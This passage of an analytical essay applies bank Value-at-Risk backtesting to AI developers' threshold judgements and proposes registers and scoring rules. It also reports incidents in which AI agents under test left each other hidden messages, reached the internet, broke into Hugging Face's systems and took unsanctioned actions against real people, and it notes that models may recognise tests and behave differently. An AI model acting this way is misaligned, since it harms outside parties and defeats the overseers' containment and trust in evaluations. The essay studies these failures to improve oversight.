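Berkowitz and O'Brien also tried a GARCH method that used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its current positions. At five of the six banks, it gave a lower average VaR than the bank's own model, and losses exceeded the GARCH VaR on about 1% of days. The excess losses were no larger in total than under the banks' models, so those more elaborate models had required more capital without giving better protection.

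The gap was wider in Canada. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, collected data on 7,354 trading days from the annual reports of the six largest banks. They expected 74 exceptions and found two. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

Part of the overstatement was probably innocent. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement to both extreme caution and banks' habit of underestimating the effect of diversification. If one division has a VaR of $3 million and another has a VaR of $4 million, and their results are independent and normally distributed, the VaR for both together is $5 million. A bank that adds the two figures reports $7 million, which is 40% too much. US rules required this kind of addition when a bank estimated VaR separately for its major risk categories. Fee income also kept losses down, as described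 earlier.

### Why a count of exceptions favours overstatement

The traffic-light zones set a maximum number of exceptions but no minimum, so a bank can improve its result by overstating its VaR. If the bank whose accurate one-day VaR is $2.33 million reports $3.49 million instead, its losses exceed the reported figure on about one day in 4,100, and it has no exceptions in 94% of years. If it reports the accurate figure, it leaves the green zone by bad luck in about one year in nine.

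Overstating VaR does raise the bank's capital requirement, which is proportional to VaR. The table uses the 1996 multipliers and assumes normally distributed results.

| Reported VaR | Exceptions expected per year | Chance of leaving the green zone | Average capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.88m (about a fifth too low) | 7.5 | 87% | $21.6m |
| $2.33m (accurate) | 2.5 | 11% | $22.4m |
| $3.49m (half too high) | 0.06 | Almost none | $33.1m |

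Understating VaR saves the bank almost 4% of its capital, even after the higher multiplier. The penalty schedule alone therefore gives a bank a slight reason to understate its risk, although overstating it improves the exception count. Holding $10.7 million in extra capital for a clean record looks like a poor bargain, so the cautious banks probably had other motives, such as avoiding supervisors' questions and bad publicity. Begley and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that banks have enough discretion over their risk models to under-report risk when capital is expensive.

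An AI developer may face a better trade-off than a bank, because a developer that already has strong safeguards in place gives up little by declaring that its next AI model needs them too.

### Clean records before a crisis

The Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to the trade press article *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. With an accurate risk model, the chance of eight years without an exception is about two in a billion, so UBS's VaR had almost certainly been too high before that quarter, and it was far too low by the end of it. Credit Suisse had seven exceptions in the same quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

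O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same reversal at five large US banks. Before June 2007, average VaR was roughly twice the loss that each bank exceeded on 1% of days, and there were almost no exceptions. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. At those rates, a bank would have seven to 25 exceptions a year. VaR took months to catch up with the losses. It rose sharply in 2008, but so did exceptions, according to Alexander Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk*.

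When O'Brien and Szerszen combined the calm years with the crisis, large errors in the two periods cancelled out, and the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. Similar errors may have cancelled out in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, where 15 global banks averaged 0.62 exceptions a quarter between 2002 and 2012, almost exactly what 99% coverage implies.

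Banks still leave the green zone when markets are turbulent. JPMorgan's multiplier rose to 3.5 in 2025 after a third successive cluster of exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The latest cluster came in a quarter when US banks earned record trading revenue. The best-documented case of a firm changing its risk model to get a better result is an earlier one, also at JPMorgan.

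### How JPMorgan halved its VaR in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, in effect bets on whether companies would repay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion, and a Senate subcommittee investigated. The subcommittee's chairman summarised the findings in a letter to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

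In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and therefore its capital requirement. The traders estimated that selling enough positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million. The office's head of credit trading proposed changing three risk models instead. He expected this to remove $7 billion of risk-weighted assets, compared with $2 billion from changing the positions. An analyst had been working since early summer on a new VaR method meant to produce lower figures.

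In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the whole bank four days in a row. Staff hurried the new method through approval, telling colleagues that it should cut VaR by 44%. The bank's internal reviewers approved it with questions still open. On the method's first day in use, VaR fell by 50%, which ended the breach although the positions had not changed. The traders kept buying, and in three months the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion without another breach.

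The analyst justified the change to investigators by saying that losses should have exceeded the old VaR on at least five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If the old 95% VaR had been accurate, the chance of a year with no such losses would have been about three in a million. The old method had therefore almost certainly overstated the risk of the previous year's positions. But this was no evidence that the new method was right, or that the old one would overstate the risk of a portfolio three times the size. When the subcommittee later compared the two methods over 2012, it found the old one much more accurate.

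Overstated VaR thus did harm that the capital figures don't show, because it produced a clean backtesting record that staff could cite when they wanted a lower VaR.

The reported losses were unreliable too, because the traders had overvalued their positions. The bank later added $660 million to the first quarter's losses, bringing them to more than $1.4 billion. A bank that understates both its VaR and its losses can pass a backtest with a faulty risk model. In May the bank concluded that the new method was understating risk and went back to the old one, which nearly doubled VaR. The new method understated risk partly because staff had made errors when entering trading data into spreadsheets by hand.

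JPMorgan also had a nearly correct forecast. At the end of February, a separate measure of losses in a bad year put the office's risk at $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager called the figure "garbage". The OCC later found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR methods that its own reviewers had disapproved. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reported that an OCC official agreed at the Senate hearing that the new measurements should have been a red flag.

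### One portfolio, many answers

A bank can get a lower capital figure without breaking a rule if the rules allow several methods. The Basel Committee asked 15 large banks to calculate capital for the same hypothetical portfolios and published the results in 2013. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the difference came from supervisors, who had set different multipliers, but much came from the banks' own choices, such as how many years of data to use.

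The European Banking Authority has since made such comparisons annual in the EU. National supervisors use the results to question banks whose figures are far below the rest.

These exercises show how much the choice of method matters, and they can be run without waiting for losses. But they can't show which answer is right. The bank that reported €13 million may have had the best risk model. If all 15 banks had used data from calm years, they could have agreed closely and all been wrong.

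### Precautionary judgements that nobody can score

An AI developer can get a perfect record more easily than a bank can. If the developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, that statement is true whether it thinks the chance is 2% or 90%, so no later result can prove it wrong. A bank that overstates VaR can at least be detected, because it will have too few exceptions.

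Acting on such a judgement may be right, because unneeded safeguards usually do less damage than missing ones and a developer should not have to wait for certainty. But the judgement is no evidence of how well the developer forecasts. A careful company with ten dangerous AI models could make ten such judgements in a row, and so could a company that had stopped trying to measure its models.

Follow-up tests of the same AI models would help distinguish the two. If nine of the ten prove well below the threshold, the developer is overcautious, much as the Canadian banks were. Another warning sign would be if a developer repeated the same wording for each new AI model without building a better test.

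The JPMorgan case suggests why overcautious evaluations can reduce safety as well as accuracy. After several false alarms, staff who want weaker safeguards can cite them as proof that the evaluations overstate risk. They may be right about past evaluations, as JPMorgan's analyst was about past forecasts, but the next AI model could still be as dangerous as its evaluation indicates.

### Testing too gently

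A developer can also keep scores low, even unintentionally, by eliciting a model's capabilities poorly. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy updates page that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models' capabilities was low, and began tracking such gaps.

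Leaving repeated attempts out of a test can make a large difference when an attacker can see which attempt worked. An AI model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

One low score is weak evidence of poor elicitation, since the AI model may lack the ability. A log of the developer's work would be more informative, because it would show whether staff looked for bugs mainly in the evaluations that scored above the limit. Consistently higher scores from outside evaluators with the same budget would also suggest poor elicitation.

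### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose an AI model's true score on a set of 100 hacking tasks is 52, and the developer's limit is 50. Scores vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of six tasks. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the reported score will be genuine, but it will average 47, and the model will usually appear to be below the limit.

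JPMorgan had a similar choice. The analyst who built the new VaR method also proposed dividing the credit portfolio between two capital calculations in whichever way gave the lowest total. He called the split "a matter of labeling". The bank let the office make the initial division on that basis, but the office could not then move existing positions between the two.

To expose selective reporting, someone has to know which tests the developer planned. If the developer registers 20 tests and publishes results for 14, readers can ask about the other six. Without a register, outsiders depend on the developer to disclose what it left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The company had redacted an entire incident that Claude judged among the most informative about alignment.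 In a review published with the report, Claude argued that Anthropic could have released a less detailed account. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

In the same report, Anthropic corrected its February report, which had not considered the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its AI models. For 11 months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on those platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Publishing such a correction is the opposite of selective reporting. Readers should be more suspicious of a developer that never corrects anything, just as a supervisor should wonder about a bank that never has an exception.

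### Rewording a threshold as AI models approach it

AI developers write their own thresholds and can rewrite them, whereas a bank cannot redefine an exception as a loss twice as large as VaR. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, observe that financial firms sometimes change the rules to their advantage in ways that others only partly see. They relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

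On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for AI models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the February wording with the wording in the July version.

| | February 2026 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI model can do | "Significantly help" people create or obtain such weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a team could do the whole job from design to deployment |
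| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What it replaces | Not stated | Recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

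The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to cross, because an AI model can help a great deal without replacing a leading specialist. Two other changes make it easier to cross. The last row now counts a smaller catastrophe, and the fixed comparison with 2023 means that each new AI model no longer has to add something to the tools already available. On balance the new wording is clearer, but an AI model that gives strong partial help can now fall below the threshold.

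Anthropic gives only one reason for the revision in its change log, which is "to better track the threat model of concern". It doesn't state there whether any existing AI model was close to the old threshold, or whether the change altered a judgement.

The Next Web reported that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's AI models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the revised threshold. That finding might have led to a different conclusion under the February wording, though not necessarily, because the older threshold also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The outcome matters because, under both versions, Anthropic planned to respond to a crossed threshold by extending its existing protections to a wider range of uses.

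Other entries in the log make the sequence easier to judge.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only further evaluation | The levels first considered would not call for those safeguards |
| February 2026 | Of two thresholds for automated AI research, only the higher remains | Part of a full rewrite explained in a separate post |
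| April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" means progress in AI, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | The progress condition is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing | Discussion had raised the question |

Two weeks before the February change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower research threshold, but admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Removing the threshold meant that nobody would have to declare it crossed. Scrutiny would continue, because Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports on all future AI models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever the threshold judgement.

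The July clarification also has a practical effect. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is a ninefold yearly increase in effective computing power, which combines more computing with better methods. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one. If progress without AI's help would have slowed to a threefold increase, and AI brings it back to ninefold, AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but the threshold's progress condition is not met. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This reasoning is coherent, but a reader of the February version could easily have expected the condition to be met.

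A single change proves little, since early thresholds were vague and a company should improve them. Anthropic also publishes marked-up versions, so critics can see what changed. A pattern of changes made just as AI models approached a threshold would be more worrying, especially if most of them made the threshold harder to cross. The October 2024, February and July changes all narrowed what would trigger a response. The May change also narrowed it in one respect, but loosened the requirements in others.

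### AI models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

An AI model could distort its own test results even if everyone at the developer is honest. Banking has no counterpart to this, because a bond portfolio's losses do not shrink when someone calculates its VaR. People at a bank can distort the calculation, as JPMorgan's traders did, but they are separate from the portfolio, and investigators can read their emails and interview them.

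### Common test sets

The hypothetical-portfolio exercises would transfer well to AI. Several evaluators, including the developer, could test the same frozen AI model on the same tasks with the same budget, and a registrar would publish all the scores. If there were five equally good evaluators, the developer's score would have a one in five chance of being the lowest, and a one in 625 chance of being the lowest for four AI models in a row. Four lowest scores in a row would therefore be strong evidence of weak elicitation, and the registrar could find it without waiting for anyone to misuse an AI model.

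The exercise would reveal differences between evaluators but not the mistakes they share, including any caused by an AI model that behaves differently in tests. The developer might also make a special effort on the common tasks but not on its private ones, or the common tasks might get into training data. The Next Web reported that some evaluations had leaked into Anthropic's training data. Evaluators should therefore keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

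The Senate letter went further, urging regulators to promote standard risk models and give banks less discretion. A single official evaluation would similarly stop AI developers from choosing the easiest test. But an error in it would affect every developer at once, so it would work better as a check on developers' own evaluations than as a replacement for them.

### Running old and new thresholds together

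Demos, an American advocacy group, criticised JPMorgan for not running its new VaR method beside the old one for several months. SR 11-7 already called for parallel testing. A few months would probably have been enough to show whether the new method, which roughly halved VaR, was accurate. If the old 95% VaR was accurate and results were normally distributed, losses would exceed half of it on about 20% of days. In 60 trading days the new method would then have had about 12 exceptions, compared with three if it was accurate.

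A developer that rewords a threshold could likewise publish its judgement under both wordings for the next two years. This would take little extra work, because the tests and evidence would be the same. The developer should also apply the new wording to its older AI models to show which past judgements would change. If the two wordings always led to the same conclusion, the change was harmless. If an AI model crossed only the old threshold, the stricter safeguards would stay until an outside reviewer agreed that the old wording had been mistaken.

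Running the old and new thresholds in parallel does not help if the old one is too vague. "Significantly help" has no stated baseline, so a developer could interpret it in its own favor and report that the AI model crossed neither threshold. To prevent this, the registrar would need to fix an interpretation of the old wording, with an example of a test result that would cross the threshold, before the developer announced the new wording.

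### Making excess caution count

To discourage overstatement, a score has to get worse when a forecast is too high as well as when it is too low. For a 99% VaR, one suitable rule is:

daily score = 0.01 × VaR + any loss beyond VaR

Lower scores are better. For the bank with an accurate VaR of $2.33 million, the average score is about $27,000. Reporting $3.49 million raises it to $35,000, and reporting half the accurate VaR raises it to $72,000. The score still penalizes understatement more, as it should, but a bank can no longer get a perfect record by overstating its VaR.

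A developer could use the same rule for a limit that a later test result has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The weight on the limit becomes 0.1 because the forecast allows a 10% chance that the result will exceed it. Suppose the number of tasks an AI model solves in the later test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Stated limit | Average charge for the limit | Average excess | Average score |
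|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks | 5.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 60 tasks | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 100 tasks | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

A limit of 100, the numerical version of "cannot rule out", can never be wrong, but it gets the worst score of the three.

When a developer judges only whether a model is above or below a threshold, it should attach a probability to that judgement, and the registrar should score it with Brier's rule. This would penalise exaggerated probabilities without penalising precautions. Suppose a developer gives each of ten AI models a 60% chance of being above a threshold, and only two are. It scores 0.64, whereas stating 20% for each would have given it a better score of 0.32. The developer could still have applied the stronger safeguards to all ten, because a 20% chance of catastrophic ability may be reason enough to use them.

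Someone would still have to test the AI models that the developer had decided to treat as dangerous. The developer has little reason to pay for this, since the safeguards are in place and the test could only confirm what it had said or embarrass it. The registrar could choose some of these models at random and pay for the tests from a fee on all developers. A developer that proved overcautious would at least learn which safeguards it could relax, and the test results would be better evidence for relaxing them than a record without misses.

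## A trial backtest of public AI threshold decisions, 2025 to 2026

Nobody keeps a register of threshold judgements yet, but there have been enough public ones since early 2025 to try the scoring by hand. The table covers eight cases about what AI models can do. A separate table further down covers failures of safeguards and test environments, since a company can judge a model's ability correctly and still fail to contain it.

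No company said in advance what outcome would show whether its decision was right, so the verdicts rest on whatever evidence turned up later. That gives the scorer some of the freedom that a register is meant to remove, and another scorer could reasonably change one or two verdicts.

| Date | Forecast or judgement | What followed | Time to learn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Most experts in a survey: AI will match top virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030 | Tests suggested that an AI model had done so by April 2025 | Months | Miss |
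| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 may be above the threshold for helping novices make weapons | No dated follow-up test | Unknown | Cannot be scored |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 is below that threshold | Anthropic still treated it as below in February 2026 | Unknown | Cannot be scored |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: first High classification in biology, as a precaution | No dated follow-up test | Unknown | Cannot be scored |
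| February 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 cannot do all of an entry-level researcher's work | Later evidence, including from stronger AI models, agrees | Three to six months | Right, provisionally |
| April 2026 | No threshold judgement, only a trend in exploiting software flaws | Claude Mythos Preview came about seven months ahead of the trend | About two months | Cannot be scored |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol is High in cyber ability, not Critical | It played a small part in a real intrusion, but did worse than Astra in tests | Weeks | Cannot be scored |
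| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | OpenAI concluded that it was | 25 days | Cannot be scored |

Only two of the eight cases in the table can be scored. The one miss was a judgement by outside experts, which leaves one scored judgement by a developer.

### The virology forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems in a written test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

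An early arrival does not by itself make a date forecast wrong, because an expert whose median date is six years away is giving AI a 50% chance of getting there sooner. But if that expert thinks the chance is the same every year, the chance of it happening in the first six months is only about 6%. The outcome was therefore surprising, though not impossible, on that expert's own view. The survey counts as one miss, not dozens, because all the experts were forecasting the same event.

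Lack of precision fits best among the causes that the Basle committee listed in 1996. The gap between the survey and the result was so short that the experts had probably misjudged how good AI models already were. A sudden advance in AI would instead count as a market shift. However, the miss concerns a written test, and novices using mid-2025 AI models in the laboratory trial described earlier gained much less than such scores would suggest.

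### A judgement that went against a test score

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic declared Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold its policy then called AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets this threshold at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company.

Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence between Opus 4.6 and an entry-level researcher if the AI model scored below 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks. In its February Risk Report, the company disclosed a score of 0.613. The AI model had also come close to the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic relied instead on its survey of 16 staff, who cited the AI model's inability to manage ambiguous work lasting a week.

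Under SR 11-7, a bank would have logged this as an override. The override may have been reasonable, because the test designer had set the 0.6 line by judgement and the score barely passed it. Later evidence also supports Anthropic's decision. METR agreed in May that the risk was very low, despite its doubts about the report's evidence. In August, Zvi noted that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were starting to think that AI could replace junior employees within several months. These engineers had stronger models than Opus 4.6 and still saw this as a future change.

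The verdict is therefore "right", but only provisionally, because Anthropic's staff supplied much of the evidence. The case also shows a limit of backtesting, which gives a correct answer the same mark whether the reasoning was good or poor. Reviewers would still need to examine the methods of a developer with a good record.

The judgement soon went out of date. Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month before METR finished reviewing the February report. METR pointed out that neither the report nor its own review applied to the new AI model. A VaR forecast lasts only one day, but the bank makes a new one every evening.

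Anthropic's next judgement, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, is harder to score because METR's range for the speed-up, given earlier, is consistent with the judgement being either right or wrong.

### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on the blog appsecadventures (2026), summarises the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of the model. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no AI model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

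Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%. Epoch AI looked at the wider public evidence and also found a real jump, estimating that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

Seven months is a large error for planning, because a developer that relied on the trend would have expected to need stronger cyber safeguards in November but needed them in April. But nobody had made a threshold judgement that the jump could refute. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed further study, and none of the four risk categories in its February report covers cyberattacks. Zvi still found this omission odd in August.

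If Anthropic had registered a forecast based on the trend, the jump would have counted as a miss. For the reasons given earlier, a market shift would have been a weak excuse.

Anthropic did publish something close to a register entry in February, in the part of its Risk Report about sabotage by AI models. It listed conditions under which its argument might no longer cover a new AI model, including:

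- a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic used to gauge an AI model's capacity for subtle harmful actions;
- at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning as the previous AI model;
- an improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025;
- use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the AI model was doing.

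Mythos Preview probably met the condition about reasoning, since Zvi reports that it was several months above the trend line on Anthropic's capability index. If so, the February argument stopped applying within weeks, but that doesn't mean it was wrong. Such conditions would be worth including in every register entry because they help readers notice when an old judgement no longer applies.

### Three precautions

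When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was an earlier version of the lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's current policy, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

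Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if it concluded the model was below the threshold. This case could have been scored if Anthropic had set a date and named a test. Without them, a finding in either direction would be consistent with its statement.

Anthropic had also anticipated the decision when it launched the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, acknowledging a "very real possibility" that its next models would need the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them before any model required them. Preparing early was sensible, but the prediction is weak evidence of good forecasting because Anthropic also decided whether to apply the safeguards.

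OpenAI's first High classification in biology cannot be scored for much the same reason. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its AI models were approaching the High threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it classified a model as High as a precaution. The classification agreed with the warning, but OpenAI made both.

Astra comes closer to a real test. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and 25 days later OpenAI concluded that it was. The evidence had improved in the meantime. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two unreported flaws during that test. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained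 full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

These results make the September conclusion credible, but the August statement was not a successful forecast, because no result could have proved "cannot rule out" wrong. If OpenAI had stated a 60% chance on 7 August, its Brier score would have been 0.32, compared with 1.28 for a stated 20% chance. Even with a stated probability, an outside evaluator should have judged the outcome.

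The consequences are also hard to attribute. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both growing concern about Astra and a separate security incident in July. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then held back its largest run until 28 August. Astra's rating alone might have led to a shorter delay.

### Two ratings that a retest could settle

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 and applied only the standard safeguards to Sonnet 4, in effect judging that it was below the weapons threshold. In February 2026 Sonnet 4 was still widely used and was the most capable model that Anthropic kept under those safeguards.

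This would be the easiest unscored judgement to check. An outside laboratory could test a frozen copy of the model with the best tools of 2026, within a budget set in advance. Anthropic's 2025 policy already considered six months of accumulated elicitation improvements sufficient reason for a full new assessment. Publishing such reassessments would have given outsiders part of the evidence they need.

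GPT-5.6 Sol is the best candidate for a miss by a developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during cyber evaluations in July. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and nobody had directed them to attack. An unreleased research model similar in scale to Sol did most of this, but Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset.

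The July attack resembles the new kinds of attack on hardened targets described in OpenAI's definition of Critical, yet OpenAI called Astra the first model it had placed at that level. One possible explanation is that Hugging Face's systems did not count as hardened. Another is that a single agent might have failed, because the agents pooled their discoveries and used an exceptional amount of computing. In OpenAI's later tests, Sol was also clearly worse than Astra at turning flaws into working attacks.

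The evidence shows why "hardened" needs an agreed meaning before the test, though it does not show that Sol was Critical. OpenAI has already run Sol and Astra on the same 20 flaws. If it had set a Critical score for that test in advance, readers could see whether each model reached it. The research model should have an entry too, since it did more damage than the product OpenAI rated.

### When the safeguards failed

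The next table concerns assumptions about safeguards. All three proved wrong, whatever the AI models' true abilities were.

| When | Assumption | What happened | When the organisation found out | Public | Closest 1996 cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic's biological filters run wherever they are needed | They did not run on contractors' traffic | After about 11 months | 14 August 2026 | Faulty integrity |
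| May to July 2026 | OpenAI's test environments keep agents apart and off the internet | Agents communicated, got online and entered Hugging Face's systems | 19 July, 68 days after the first unauthorised message | 21 July 2026 | Faulty integrity and lack of precision |
| 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI can safely give agents under test open internet access | Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations | 28 July | 4 August 2026 | Trading during the day |

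The contractor case is the simplest. A setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging that could have revealed the problem. The Next Web reports that about 133 million exchanges bypassed the filters, and that many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search what people had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

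That result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. Reading a random sample would not help much. If 299 sampled exchanges were all harmless, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, which still allows for up to 1.3 million. A better check would be to hide known examples of misuse among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

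These filters were among the safeguards Anthropic had introduced for Opus 4. The company could therefore take the right precaution in May 2025 and still not apply it to a large group of people for almost a year. By changing its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", Anthropic in effect admitted a miss, but nobody can measure its size because neither label is a number.

OpenAI's failure had more than one cause. Its test environments relied on an internal service for installing software, and agents found ways to use that service to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. The design did not account for this route, much as a risk model might omit an important price. A team at OpenAI had also noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand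 their significance. This resembles the 1996 committee's example of an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly, because in both cases the people responsible lacked information that someone else in the organisation had.

AISI, by contrast, had knowingly allowed internet access to make its tests realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that AISI had accepted the risk with earlier AI models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The original judgement may have been sound, but the models it covered had changed, much as a bank's portfolio changes when it trades during the day.

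AISI ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

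None of the three organisations could blame its failure on bad luck, as a bank can, because none had said how often it expected its safeguards to fail.

Forecasts about safeguards should be easier to score than forecasts about catastrophic ability, because safeguard failures are more frequent and leave records. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. An outside team could repeat that measurement within weeks using new attempts.

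A forecast about a test environment should also cover stressed conditions. At OpenAI, tasks that none of its AI models had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation (198 of 898), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond the task's intended scope. An environment that contains agents while they work on solvable problems may therefore fail to contain them when they get stuck.

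### Why these cases give no miss rate

The two scored cases include one miss about capability, which is too little data for a reliable miss rate. The 95% interval around the observed 50% runs from about 1% to 99%. How the cases were selected is a worse problem than how few there are. They are in the table because they were public and notable, and notable judgements may be wrong much more or much less often than ordinary ones.

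Suppose developers make 100 judgements and five are misses. If 80% of misses become public but only 5% of correct judgements do, an observer would expect to see four misses and 4.75 correct judgements, and would estimate a miss rate of 46%. If developers instead conceal most misses, and only 5% of misses but 20% of correct judgements become public, the apparent rate falls to 1.3%. The true rate is 5% in both cases, and the public record does not show which case is closer to reality.

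In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Routine conclusions like this probably make up most of any complete record, and few people would write about one unless it proved wrong.

Misses also become visible only when someone looks for them. Anthropic searched its old evaluations in July because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents the company found, in which AI models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems through a misconfigured outside test environment. The cluster of incidents that became public in July and August may therefore partly reflect increased searching.

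An incident rate can mislead even when it is based on many runs. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, which gives a rate of one incident in 47,000. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the period, AI models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or about whether these were the only incidents. If most of the runs were short tests that gave an AI model no reason to go online, the rate in difficult cyber tests could be far higher.

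Published misuse cases have the same weakness. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Such cases can show that a judgement was wrong, but the company presents only some of the misuse it has found and cannot count what it failed to detect.

### What developers would have to publish

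A miss rate needs a complete list of judgements and a fair way of choosing which ones to check. Developers would have to publish, or give to a registrar:

- every threshold judgement, including routine ones and those about AI models used only inside the company, with the date, the exact version and the wording of the threshold;
- a probability, a deadline and a deciding outcome for each, fixed before the result is known;
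- frozen copies for outside testing, with the registrar choosing at random which judgements to test;
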